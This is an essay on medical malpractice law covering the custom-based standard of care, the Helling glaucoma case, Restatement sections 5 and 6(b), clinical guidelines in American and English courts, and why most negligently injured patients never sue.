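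Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40. Carey put the incidence in that age group at about 1 in 25,000, against two or three per cent in older patients. The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict, held them negligent as a matter of law, and ordered a new trial on damages only. It reasoned that the pressure test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as a patient over 40. The judges quoted Hand's passage about a profession that lags behind.

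Three of the nine judges agreed with the result but were uneasy about the reasoning. Justice Utter thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors unreasonable when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, or liability without fault, because the doctors were better able than the patient to bear the loss.

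The majority never compared the cost of testing everybody with the benefit. Apart from the incidence of 1 in 25,000, the figures here are illustrative. If losing one's sight is a loss of $1,000,000, the expected loss is $40 per patient. A $5 test that always found the disease in time would be worth doing. But a single pressure reading misses many people with glaucoma, and some healthy people have high readings. If the test catches half the cases, it prevents only $20 of loss per patient. If 5 per cent of patients have a false alarm, and each false alarm leads to $400 of further tests, the follow-up adds $20 per patient, bringing the total cost to $25.

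| Per patient under 40 (illustrative) | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without testing | $40 | $40 |
| Loss that the test prevents | $40 | $20 |
| Price of the test | $5 | $5 |
| Cost of false alarms | $0 | $20 |
| Net result | $35 gain | $5 loss |

With the imperfect test, doctors who examined 25,000 young patients would spend $625,000, send about 1,250 healthy people for further tests, and have an even chance of saving one person's sight. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each follow-up cost $300 instead of $400, the test would break even, and below $300 it would be worth doing. The court had no evidence on these points except the incidence. Utter mentioned that an abnormal reading requires further tests, but did not ask how many healthy patients would need them.

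The same arithmetic supports the profession's practice of testing patients over 40. At an incidence of 2 per cent, even the imperfect test prevents $10,000 of expected loss per patient, so testing them is worthwhile on almost any assumptions. But a limit of 35 might have been better, and nobody at the trial seems to have offered a calculation for any age.

A court hearing a malpractice claim sees the patient whom a test would have saved, but not the thousands who would have paid for it and gained nothing, which is one reason to leave screening policy to the profession. According to the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, the official comments to the new Restatement note that critics have "roundly criticized" *Helling* and that it "is regarded as anomalous". The decision never spread widely, but it survived in Washington. The state's legislature passed a statute on the medical standard of care in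 1975, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state Supreme Court held that a doctor's duty could still exceed the profession's usual practice.

### What peers regard as competent

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, chose a position between custom and Helling in the medical malpractice part of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Section 5 requires a provider to use the skill and care that peers would have "regarded as competent" in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge at the time, the resources available where the provider works, and anything the provider had told the patient about their own skill.

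Daniel Aaron, a doctor and lawyer, told Medical Economics (2025) that under the traditional test the question was "What do most doctors do?" Under Section 5, the question is what doctors believe. The two answers usually match, but they differ when doctors know that a common practice is poor and continue it because they are busy, because it pays, or out of habit. A defendant can then no longer win by proving that everyone else did the same. Wyoming's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 1981, when it refused to excuse negligence on the ground that others practised "the same kind of negligence".

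Helling would probably have lost under section 5. Every expert at her trial thought that omitting the test was proper for a patient of her age, so her doctors' peers regarded their care as competent. A jury applying section 5 cannot decide for itself, as the Washington court did, that a profession's sincere view is wrong.

The drafters argued over how much weight to give custom. Peters describes an early version that treated custom as "at least presumptively establishing the standard of care". The fiercest objections came from the patients' side, which thought the draft still gave custom too much weight, although Peters had expected defence lawyers to attack the move away from custom. The drafters removed the presumption, and the Institute's council accepted a compromise in January 2024. The revised comments describe prevailing practices as "usually" competent and often a useful benchmark.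 They also state that it is no defence that many other providers give similarly deficient care, and include an example in which a patient successfully challenges an obsolete custom. Members approved the Restatement in May 2024.

Peters thinks the presumption would have confused courts without changing many results, because the patient already has to prove that the care was unreasonable. He is probably right about the formal burden. But the patients' lawyers had reason to resist the presumption, because the defence could use its closing speech to remind jurors that the judge had told them to presume a common practice is adequate.

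The drafters also declined to define the standard as what a reasonable physician would do. Peters believes they feared that jurors would take this as permission to invent their own medical norms. He sees little practical difference, since the patient would need an expert either way. Other readers don't seem to have noticed the distinction. For example, UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a supplement to a law school casebook, describes section 5 as a "reasonable physician" standard that custom informs but does not determine.

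Many states had stopped relying on custom long before 2024. By 2000, Peters counted 12 jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard, together the roughly 40 per cent he reports. Later unpublished research found that some of these states had returned to the language of custom, though Peters maintains that none treats it as conclusive. Larry Stewart, a lawyer who advised the Restatement project, collected jury instructions from all fifty states in 2023 and concluded that a majority now use a reasonable-physician test or something close to it, even where appeal courts still use older wording. Any exact count is doubtful because many states' courts contradict themselves.

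New Jersey shows how unclear the law can be. Its standard jury instruction refers to the skill that the average physician normally possesses and uses, which sounds like custom. But in *Klimko v. Rose*, the state's Supreme Court said in a footnote that a professional custom is not conclusive when a risk is obvious and a precaution is available. In a later case, *Marshall v. Klebanov*, the court returned to the phrase "accepted medical practice". The state's affidavit of merit statute requires an expert to state that the care fell outside "acceptable" standards. The Healthcare Perspectives Blog raises the question of whether the difference between "accepted" and "acceptable" is only semantic. Under section 5 the difference would matter, since a practice can be common, and in that sense accepted, without being acceptable to the doctors who follow it.

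Courts have been slow to take up section 5. In early 2025 the Healthcare Perspectives Blog found no reported opinion that examined the new Restatement. The US Supreme Court has since cited it, in both the majority and dissenting opinions in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*). That case was about free speech and Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, so it neither adopted nor rejected section 5. State law sets the standard of care in malpractice claims, but *2025 Civil Justice Update* (Behrens, 2026) does not list the subject among the main trends in state legislation. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, predicts that states will adopt the Restatement at different times and to different degrees, and advises doctors that many courts will keep relying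 heavily on prevailing practice for now.

The headache patient would have a hard case in most places. In England, the defence's expert could give a logical basis for not scanning, since a CT scan involves radiation and has a very small chance of finding a bleed in someone with an ordinary headache and a normal examination. Under section 5, the patient would need an expert to testify that competent doctors regard the omission as substandard, whatever they usually do. Only a court prepared to follow Helling could find for the patient without such evidence, though a head CT is more expensive and more harmful than the pressure test.

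### The radical mastectomy

Custom can protect care that does patients more harm than good. The strongest example in Peters's article is the radical mastectomy, a breast cancer operation that removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. The American surgeon William Halsted popularised it in the late nineteenth century. He believed that breast cancer spreads in an orderly way through neighbouring tissue, so removing more tissue would cure more women. The operation left many women with a sunken chest and a swollen, weakened arm. According to Peters, cancer specialists were so sure of its benefits that they prevented clinical trials for decades.

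The surgeon Bernard Fisher finally began a large randomised trial in 1971. He and his colleagues assigned 1,665 women either to the radical operation or to less extensive surgery, in some cases with radiotherapy. In 2002 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, after 25 years, the radical operation had produced no significant advantage in survival. Peters calls the procedure "worthless", which is too strong, since removing the tumour did help many women and only the removal of extra tissue was worthless.

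Before the trial, a custom-based standard would have protected surgeons who performed the radical operation competently and exposed to liability any who did a smaller one. Peters reports that university doctors have often told him it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use discredited methods. But the alternatives to custom would not have helped these patients much. An English judge applying Bolitho would have found Halsted's theory logical, although it was mistaken. Under section 5, a jury would have heard that nearly all surgeons regarded the operation as competent. Even a court as bold as Washington's would have lacked the evidence to condemn the operation, because the profession had not allowed anyone to collect it.

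Section 5 would have made a difference later, once surgeons knew the results but some carried on as before. Such delays are common, and Peters cites research in which doctors took as long as a decade to adopt a better practice that nobody disputed. The new standard can therefore help discoveries reach general use sooner, but it can't correct an error that the whole profession sincerely shares.

### Whether the legal standard changes what doctors do

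If doctors pay no attention to the legal standard, replacing custom would affect who receives compensation but not how patients are treated. The best evidence on whether they do comes from an earlier reform, in which states abandoned the locality rule and began to judge doctors by national standards. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Michael Frakes measured how far each state's use of various treatments and diagnostic procedures differed from the national rate, and compared the change in states that switched with the change in those that did not. After a switch, the gap shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. For example, if a state's surgeons had been performing an operation on 30 per cent of eligible patients when the national figure was 20 per cent, their rate would have fallen to between 25 and 27 per cent.

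This is a large effect for a change in a legal rule that many doctors could not have described. The rule may have influenced them through insurers, hospital lawyers and medical training. States did not choose the date of their reforms at random, so some other change could have contributed. That change would have had to push high-use states down and low-use states up at about the same time. Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health. Doctors had moved towards the national average, which was not necessarily better than their previous practice.

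Frakes and the doctor and economist Anupam Jena measured quality more directly in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), using national hospital discharge records and measures based on those of a federal health research agency. Quality appeared to improve where a reform held doctors to a higher standard than before. Where a reform arguably allowed lower-quality care, they found no evidence that quality declined. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a negligent doctor or their insurer has to pay, also had no detectable effect on quality.

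The difference between the two kinds of reform is encouraging for supporters of section 5 because it suggests that raising the standard can help patients, while relaxing it may do little harm. But both studies examined a move from local to national standards, and a national standard can still be based on custom. Neither measured the effect of courts judging care by what doctors regard as competent rather than by what they usually do.

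## How following a guideline protects a clinician, and where the protection ends

A clinical practice guideline is a set of written recommendations on care that a professional or public body issues. It can be better evidence of what competent doctors accept than one expert's impression of colleagues' habits. If a specialist society advises against routine scans for ordinary headaches, the doctor who sent the headache patient home would want to cite that advice in court. The patient's lawyer would look for a guideline that recommends a scan. Either side could use a guideline only if the rules of evidence allowed it.

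### How a guideline reaches the jury

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof that its content is true. They exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. A guideline is hearsay because the committee that wrote it is not in court. According to *A Bridge Too Far* (Stewart and Peck, 2025), lawyers usually rely on the exception in the federal rule on "learned treatises", and the states have similar rules. An expert witness must either rely on the guideline or be questioned about it in cross-examination, and that expert, another expert or the judge must accept it as a reliable authority. A lawyer may then read the relevant passage aloud, but the jurors do not get a copy.

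Patients and doctors both use guidelines as evidence. *Practice Guidelines as the Standard of Care?* (Finder, 2002) describes a survey of reported cases from 1980 to 1994 in which patients used them much more successfully than doctors. In *James v. Woolley*, a newborn's arm was paralysed during delivery. The patient's expert relied on a bulletin from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which advised a caesarean if a woman with gestational diabetes was having a baby of more than 4,000 grams. The Alabama Supreme Court held that this evidence entitled the family to a jury trial. In a Washington, D.C. case about a catastrophic brain injury, the hospital argued that national anaesthesia standards only "encouraged" carbon dioxide monitors. The appeal court still accepted the standards as support for the patient's expert, because reasonable care can require more than the mandatory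 minimum.

The survey probably understates how much guidelines help doctors, because claims that are never brought don't appear in the law reports. A lawyer who finds that the doctor followed a clear national guideline has good reason to turn the case down.

According to Finder, nearly all guidelines carry a disclaimer that they are not the legal standard of care. The anaesthesia case shows that cautious wording doesn't keep a guideline out of court, but the opposing side's expert can quote that wording.

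### What section 6(b) of the Restatement allows

Section 5 of the American Law Institute's new Restatement bases the standard of care on what a doctor's peers regard as competent. Under section 6(b), a provider may rebut a patient's claim with evidence of having complied with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline. That evidence can also be enough for a jury to find that the provider met an acceptable standard, even without a defence expert on the standard of care, though the jury is free to reject it.

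Hall (2026), a law professor and one of the three reporters who drafted the Restatement, explains the rule in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* with an example about mammograms. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel created by the federal health department, advises that women at ordinary risk of breast cancer do not need screening more than once every two years. In the example, a doctor explains the pros and cons to a low-risk patient and tells her that she can skip the annual scan. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns that she has stage 3 cancer. Her expert testifies that annual screening is better and would have found the tumour earlier. The doctor would ordinarily need an expert to answer that testimony, but under section 6(b) the Task Force's recommendation is enough to get the defence to the jury.

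If the patient has no expert on the standard of care and relies only on an American Cancer Society recommendation of annual mammograms, her claim fails before it reaches the jury. She may use the recommendation to support an expert's opinion, but not to replace one. The drafters call this difference "asymmetric" in their official comments. The Healthcare Perspectives Blog welcomes it as a safeguard against "cookbook medicine", in which doctors follow written recipes for fear of being sued.

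The doctor's advantage is limited because, according to the comments, some expert testimony will usually still be necessary to show that the guideline is authoritative, how it applies to the patient, and whether the doctor complied with it. The judge decides whether a guideline is authoritative enough.

### The dispute over section 6(b)

Stewart and Peck want courts to reject section 6(b). Both are prominent lawyers on the patients' side who took part in the Restatement project. Hall, replying to their article, defends a text that he helped write.

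They first object that section 6(b) would turn hearsay into proof whenever a doctor offered a guideline, and that the patient could not cross-examine the people who wrote it. Hall replies that the section governs only what a jury may conclude from a guideline the judge has already admitted. A doctor must still satisfy the hearsay rules, and the patient can still call an expert to attack the guideline. Hall's argument is stronger on this point, and the official comments support him.

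The lack of precedent is a stronger objection. A Restatement is supposed to summarise and improve the law that courts have made, and Stewart and Peck say that no court has ever given guidelines different effects depending on which side offers them. The drafters concede that they had little case law. Their best authority is *Arpin v. United States* (2008), in which a widow sued over a trainee doctor's mistake in treating her late husband. The trial judge accepted an expert's opinion that the supervising doctor must always examine the patient in person. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeal court, rejected that finding because Medicare's payment rules did not require such an examination and the widow had not proved that the standard was higher. But he upheld the verdict because a supervisor must examine the patient if there is reason to suspect the trainee has made a mistake.

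Stewart and Peck dismiss Posner's discussion as a passing comment, while Hall regards it as a holding that supports section 6(b). Even if Hall is right, a rule about what Medicare will pay for is a weak basis for a principle about clinical guidelines. It became weaker in 2015, when Congress provided in the Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act that Medicare standards do not establish the standard of care in malpractice cases.

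The cases that Stewart and Peck cite against the section don't settle the matter either. In *Jewett* (1992), an Ohio court refused to let obstetric guidelines end a case because the patient's expert disagreed with them. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), a federal appeal court refused to let two pathology organisations' guidelines override the patient's expert, because the organisations had written them partly to protect their own members from lawsuits. Hall points out that section 6(b) would allow both results, since it doesn't make any guideline conclusive and applies only to authoritative ones. He is right that the cases are compatible with the section, but they don't establish it. Section 6(b) is best understood as a proposal that courts may adopt or ignore.

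Stewart and Peck also object that section 6(b) lets the medical profession write its own law. They quote Judge Hand's remark in the tugboat case that a calling "never may set its own tests". Hall answers that medical negligence has always been an exception to that principle, and that section 5 keeps the exception because its test is what other professionals regard as competent. If so, a document in which those professionals record their view is obviously relevant. This part of the disagreement is about section 5, since anyone who thinks jurors should be able to overrule the whole profession will dislike that section as well as section 6(b).

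On policy, Stewart and Peck argue that many guidelines are unreliable. By one count there are nearly 3,000, from more than 350 organisations, and they often conflict. Some guideline writers have a financial interest in what they recommend. In 2008 Connecticut's attorney general announced that an investigation had found flaws in how the Infectious Diseases Society of America wrote its guideline on Lyme disease, and the society agreed to review it. The review panel left the recommendations unchanged in 2010. Hall replies that the alternative to a guideline is an expert whom one side has picked and paid. He substitutes the word "experts" in a passage where Stewart and Peck list the faults of guidelines, and the complaints are just as plausible. Experts on the standard of care often know only their own experience, whereas the committee behind a good guideline has reviewed the research and consulted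 a range of practitioners.

That comparison works for a panel like the Task Force, whose members may not have substantial conflicts of interest. It is less convincing for a society whose members earn their living from the treatment it recommends. A lawyer can ask an expert witness about fees and past testimony, but can't question a committee. Much therefore depends on how strictly judges interpret "authoritative", and the drafters left the details to future cases.

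Hall's other policy argument concerns defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid being sued. If enough worried doctors order an unnecessary test, it becomes usual practice, and omitting it starts to look negligent. Guidelines that recommend restraint could break this cycle, but only if doctors trust courts to respect them. In 2002 Finder quoted Harold Sox, then the outgoing president of a leading American doctors' organisation, who knew of no doctor who had followed a peer-reviewed guideline appropriately and lost in court. Two years later Dr Daniel Merenstein described a trial about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, in which jurors rejected several national guidelines that advised caution. Doctors remember such stories, although one trial can't show how often this happens.

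Stewart and Peck object that it is unfair for a guideline to be good enough to defend a doctor but not good enough to accuse one. Mello (2001), in *Of Swords and Shields*, had raised a similar objection to state laws that let only doctors use guidelines, and concluded that courts should restrict their use by both sides. Hall's answer begins with the burden of proof. If three ways of treating a condition are acceptable, a doctor who followed any one of them was not negligent, but a doctor who did not follow a particular one may have followed another. Courts already reason like this about a drug's official instructions. Following them is good initial evidence of proper care, but departing from them does not prove negligence, because doctors often have sound reasons to prescribe a drug for a use that the regulator has not approved.

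This logic is persuasive when there are several acceptable approaches, but some guidelines leave only one. Suppose the doctor in the invented stroke case had given t-PA without any scan, contrary to every guideline. Hall's reasoning does not adequately explain why the patient should need an expert to say this was wrong. In practice, patients probably lose little, since most need an expert for other parts of the claim and many states require one before the case can start. Doctors probably gain little too, since few would go to trial with a guideline and no expert.

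### NICE guidelines in British courts

In England the main source of guidelines is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body founded in 1999. NICE asks clinicians to use its recommendations together with their own judgement and in discussion with the patient. Since 2021 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has told them they should take account of NICE guidelines when prescribing. English judges apply the professional practice test, so a guideline matters mainly as evidence of whether a responsible body of doctors would support what the defendant did.

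Judge Tindal gives the fullest discussion in *O'Brien v Guy's & St Thomas' NHS Trust* (2022). John Berry had end-stage kidney failure and depended on dialysis. In March 2017 he was in intensive care in a London hospital with a worsening infection, and Dr Meyer prescribed 400 mg of gentamicin, an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the blood. When the kidneys do not work, the drug stays in the body longer and can damage the inner ear. Berry lost much of his balance and was using a wheelchair by July. The two sides agreed that damages would be £45,000 if the hospital was liable.

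Several guidelines applied, and their dosing advice differed widely. The national guideline advised against a high once-daily dose for patients with kidney function as poor as Berry's. The hospital's general guideline recommended 2 mg per kilogram for patients on intermittent dialysis, or 169 mg for Berry, who weighed 84.5 kg. The hospital's intensive care guideline recommended an initial 5 to 7 mg per kilogram, up to 480 mg, for nearly all patients regardless of kidney function. Meyer's dose was 4.73 mg per kilogram.

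The hospital relied on its intensive care guideline, and the family relied on the others. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Departing from guidelines and balancing of risks in different medical settings* (2023) reports that Tindal called the hospital's guideline "surprisingly sloppily-drafted" and inconsistent, and held that a hospital can't set its own legal standard by writing a guideline. If Meyer's only defence had been that he followed the hospital's guideline, he might well have lost.

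The hospital won because Meyer had a good reason for the dose. An earlier dose of 80 mg had failed to control the infection, which could have killed Berry. Meyer thought he had one chance to give enough to kill the bacteria, because the drug would clear so slowly that another dose might have to wait for days. He chose slightly less than the intensive care range and ordered staff to wait until the level left from the earlier dose had fallen below a safe threshold. A kidney specialist thought the dose was three or four times too high. Tindal accepted that kidney specialists and intensive care doctors could reasonably weigh the risks differently, and judged Meyer by the standards of his own specialty.

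Tindal's summary of the law applies to other cases. A national guideline does not replace a doctor's judgement or expert evidence. A doctor who departs from a guideline is not automatically presumed negligent, but will probably have to explain why. Following a guideline is usually a good defence if it reflects responsible practice, and may help even if the guideline is unsatisfactory.

Other judges have taken the same approach. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), a man sued over a second keyhole operation on his worn knee, which he said went against NICE's guidance. He claimed a seven-figure sum, according to *Charles Bagot QC succeeds in important appeal for NHS Wales* (2019), published by the defence barrister's chambers, Gatehouse. Deka Chambers' *All things NICE* (2023) explains that the guideline left clinicians responsible for individual decisions, so the departure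 was justified. The strength of the recommendation matters, because a surgeon would find it harder to explain ignoring a firm instruction never to operate.

A guideline can also be too unclear to show whether a clinician was negligent. In *Sanderson v Guy's and St Thomas'* (2020), a baby suffered brain damage when her oxygen supply failed minutes before birth. The family argued that the trace of her heartbeat showed a prolonged slowing, and that an obstetrician who followed NICE's guideline on fetal monitoring would have delivered her sooner. Hempsons' *Sanderson v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust* reports that the guideline contradicted itself and did not cover every situation. The court found that the obstetrician had applied it reasonably and logically, and the hospital won.

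In the 2026 case *LXLP*, national and local guidelines conflicted over the treatment of a pregnant woman who carried group B streptococcus and whose waters had broken more than ten weeks early. The hospital admitted that it should have given her erythromycin, which both guidelines recommended. The hospital's own guideline, written by the consultant in charge of her care, recommended adding penicillin for women with this bacterium, but national guidance advised against giving antibiotics for it before labour "just in case". Mr Justice Kimblin gave the local guideline considerable weight but held that the hospital was not negligent in omitting penicillin, because the national guidance was the best evidence of the standard and had good medical reasons behind it. He added that a doctor who followed the local guideline in another case would not necessarily be negligent either.

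The admitted mistake over erythromycin was not enough to win the case. Coates-Walker (2026), in *LXLP*, explains that the family still had to prove that the drug would have prevented their daughter's brain damage. The research showed that erythromycin improves outcomes across many pregnancies, but not that it would have delayed this birth by more than about a week, which would not have been long enough. Kimblin called it "a fallacy to equate a recommendation in national guidance with causation". A guideline can recommend a drug because it helps one patient in ten, but a patient who sues over not receiving it has to prove that it would probably have helped her.

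Arguing that a doctor should have departed from a guideline is harder still for a patient. In *Thorp v Mehta* (2024), a claim about high blood pressure, the patient's expert thought the readings taken by a GP required immediate treatment. NICE's guidance allowed the GP to arrange monitoring first. The Expert Witness Institute reports that the expert could not explain what in the guidance required the GP to abandon monitoring. Under cross-examination, he also conceded that, on his reasoning, a colleague whom his report had cleared was negligent too.

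### Safe harbours written into statute

Some American legislatures have tried to give doctors more certainty by passing safe harbour laws, which protect anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. In the best-known experiment, in the 1990s, Maine adopted official guidelines in a few specialties, including emergency medicine and radiology. A doctor who joined the scheme and followed a guideline could use it as a complete defence, but a patient could not use it to show that the doctor had failed to follow it.

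According to a 2011 account by Gordon Smith, cited by Stewart and Peck, Maine extended the project to eight years and let it expire by 2000. Its supporters had concluded that no doctor had used the defence in court. Other states did no better. Minnesota and Florida appear never to have issued any guidelines under their schemes, Vermont seems to have abandoned its project, and Maryland repealed its law in 1999.

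The idea returned in Congress in 2014, when Representatives Andy Barr and Ami Bera introduced the Saving Lives, Saving Costs Act, which would have protected doctors who followed approved guidelines. The bill did not become law. In the same year, Allen Kachalia and colleagues published a simulation in *Health Affairs* based on 266 malpractice claims from Oregon. They estimated that such a safe harbour would have changed the outcome of about 1 per cent, or roughly three claims. They thought the larger benefit might be to patients, if the promise of protection persuaded more doctors to follow good guidelines.

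The low figure makes sense because a safe harbour protects a doctor's choice of care, and many claims are about mistakes in carrying it out. The radiologist in the invented case, for example, could follow every guideline on when and how to scan a stroke patient and still miss the bleed. A safe harbour also applies only when a guideline fits the patient and the doctor followed it, and a doctor in that position already has a strong defence under ordinary law. The simulation could not measure claims that a safe harbour would have discouraged patients from bringing, so the effect may be somewhat larger than estimated. Oregon is also only one state, but the result agrees with what happened in Maine.

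### Five questions about a patient with chest pain

A 52-year-old smoker comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor uses the HEART score, which gives zero, one or two points for each of five features: the patient's history, the heart tracing (ECG), age, risk factors, and the level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The patient gets one point each for age, smoking and a moderately suspicious history. The ECG and troponin are normal, so the total is three, which counts as low risk. Suppose a guideline from the national society of heart specialists allows doctors to send such patients home. The doctor does so, and two days later the patient has a heart attack.

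Like a bleed after t-PA, the heart attack does not by itself prove negligence. Whether the guideline protects this doctor depends on five questions.

1. Who issued it? Mello ranks professional societies' guidelines above those of health insurers, who want to control costs, and puts those of malpractice insurers in between. The national society's guideline is therefore a good defence. A discharge rule that the hospital wrote to free up beds would be a poor one, particularly in England after *O'Brien*. An issuer's standing can also change. In June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed every member of the federal vaccine advisory panel, and a court might give its advice more or less weight depending on when the panel gave it.

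2. Was it current? Courts judge a doctor by the standard on the day of treatment. If the society had by then replaced its guideline with one that required a second troponin test a few hours later, the doctor followed an outdated document. A change made after the patient went home would not make the doctor negligent. In *LXLP*, the hospital reviewed its penicillin policy and moved to the national guidance the month after the birth, and the judge still considered the earlier policy.

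3. Did it fit this patient? The score is only as good as the information that goes into it. If the patient had described crushing pain that spread to the left arm, and any competent doctor would have given two points for history, the total would have been four and the guideline would not have covered the discharge. Timing matters too. Troponin takes hours to rise, so a normal result soon after the pain began is less reassuring. Most of the argument at trial would probably be about these details.

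4. Did another guideline conflict with it? Suppose that a second respected society recommended keeping all such patients overnight. In England, the doctor would ordinarily be safe in following either, provided that responsible colleagues did the same and their reasons were logical. In the United States, the patient's expert could rely on the stricter guideline, and the jury would choose. In *Levine v. Rosen*, a breast cancer case that Finder describes, the doctor relied on one organisation's mammogram guideline and the patient's side on another's. The appeal court sent the case back and suggested that the trial judge explain the "two schools of thought" rule clearly to the jury.

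5. Did the doctor record the reasoning? Meyer explained his decision to Tindal more than five years after he prescribed the drug, and the judge believed him although the notes may not have covered everything he had considered. Few doctors should count on that. A note of the score for each feature, the time of the blood test and the advice about when to come back would let an expert check the decision. It matters even more when a doctor departs from a guideline, because the explanation is then the main defence.

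If all five answers favour the doctor, an English patient would have to show that the guideline had no logical basis, which is very difficult when a national society has weighed the risks. An American patient could still win with an expert whom the jury believed. Even under section 6(b), the guideline would only guarantee that the jury could consider the doctor's side.

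## Why most injured patients never sue

Guidelines and expert testimony matter only once a patient makes a claim, and most injured patients never do. Some were harmed by negligence and could have sued. Others received care that competent doctors accepted, although better care was available. These patients have no breach of duty to sue over, and they seldom learn that better care existed.

### Negligence without a claim

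The best-known attempt to count negligent injuries is the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Researchers reviewed more than 30,000 randomly selected records of patients in New York hospitals in 1984, looking for injuries caused by treatment rather than illness. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and Laird, 1991) reported such injuries in 3.7 per cent of hospital stays and attributed 27 per cent of them to negligence, or about one patient in a hundred. Leape (1991) attributed 75 per cent of injuries from diagnostic mishaps to negligence, compared with 17 per cent of injuries during surgery.

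Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records with malpractice claims from across the state. Eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed claims, or about 1.5 per cent when weighted to represent all New York patients. The state had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. This ratio overstates how often patients with negligent injuries filed claims, because most claims in the sample came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury.

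The New York study covered a litigious state in a litigious decade. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated it in two less litigious states, using 14,700 records from 1992. Nurses screened the records, and doctors judged whether the treatment had caused an injury and whether it was negligent. They found 161 negligent injuries, and 97 per cent of those patients did not sue. The estimated chance of a claim was 2.5 per cent after any negligent injury and only 3.8 per cent after one that caused significant or major disability.

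Eighteen patients in the sample did file claims, and the reviewers found no negligence in 14 of those cases. Eighteen claims are too few to show much about how accurately lawsuits identify negligence, though doctors often cite this result as proof that patients sue at random. The records may also have omitted some mistakes, since doctors don't record errors they don't notice. The evidence that negligently injured patients rarely sue is much stronger, because it is based on larger numbers and agrees with the New York study.

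The researchers compared 109 Colorado patients who had been injured by negligence but had not claimed with 256 people who had claimed over treatment in the same year. The non-claimants were older, with an average age of 60 against 41, and about 58 per cent were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, against 16 per cent of the claimants. They were also poorer and less badly hurt.

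Money is much of the reason most injured patients never sue. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of any payout. Lost earnings make up a large part of many awards, so a lawyer stands to earn less from a retired or unemployed patient than from a working one with the same injury. Federal rules also kept most legal aid lawyers, often the only ones in poor neighbourhoods, from taking cases that could earn a fee. Some patients never suspect a mistake. An old person who gets worse after a missed diagnosis may put it down to the illness.

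### Harm from accepted care

These counts of negligence leave out patients harmed by poor but accepted care. The Utah and Colorado reviewers called an injury negligent only if the doctor had failed to meet the standard expected in the local profession. They would not have counted a woman who lost her chest muscles to a radical mastectomy in 1965, because the operation was accepted practice then.

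Nobody has a reliable count of such patients, but Peters gives reasons to think there are many. Surgeons perform too many hysterectomies, heart bypasses and caesareans. Nearly half of doctors do not follow clinical guidelines. About one prescription in five is for a use the regulator has not approved, and most of those uses have no research behind them. None of this measures injury directly, since doctors often have sound reasons for such choices. But it is hard to believe that so much untested care does no harm.

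These patients have little chance of finding out that their treatment was inferior, because the result usually looks like the normal course of the disease. Their doctor believes in the treatment, and a second doctor will probably recommend it too. Since *McCulloch*, doctors in Britain don't have to mention alternatives that they reasonably reject. A negligence claim can't help these patients, but a no-fault scheme, which pays without proof of negligence, could help some of them.

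### Why some patients do sue

*Why Do People Sue Doctors?* (Vincent, Young and Phillips, 1994) reports a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action. Most had suffered serious, lasting effects. Besides compensation, they wanted an explanation, an admission of responsibility, and assurance that the same thing would not happen to anyone else. Where doctors had explained what went wrong, respondents found fewer than 15 per cent of the explanations satisfactory.

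Hickson, Clayton and colleagues (1992) asked 127 Florida families why they had sued over a baby's death or permanent injury around the time of birth. A third said a knowledgeable acquaintance had advised them to. About a quarter suspected a cover-up, a quarter needed money, and a fifth wanted information. Both studies are limited because they asked only people who had sued, and plenty of patients who get no proper explanation presumably also let the matter drop.

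Many claims turn out to involve no mistake, perhaps partly because some patients sue to find out what happened. Before suing, a patient often can't tell whether an injury was a known complication or an error, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to make a hospital produce its records and answer questions.

### What happens to the claims that patients bring

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Specialist doctors read each file and decided whether a medical error had injured the patient. They found no injury in 3 per cent of the claims and no error in another 37 per cent.

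Insurers and courts sorted these claims better than critics of the system suggest. They paid 73 per cent of claims involving injury from error and 28 per cent of those involving injury without error. The average payment was also larger when there had been an error, at $521,560 compared with $313,205. Still, one claim in six involved a harmful error but went unpaid, which was more common than payment without error.

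The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have influenced their judgments. They also agreed much less often about diagnosis than about surgery, so the results are least certain for cases like the missed bleed.

Even accurate compensation was slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury. Lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. This figure combines the insurers' defence costs with an assumed 35 per cent fee for the patient's lawyer, which comes out of the compensation, so patients kept only a little more than half of what the insurers spent. Claims without error accounted for at most 16 per cent of total spending, so eliminating them all would leave most of the expense in place.

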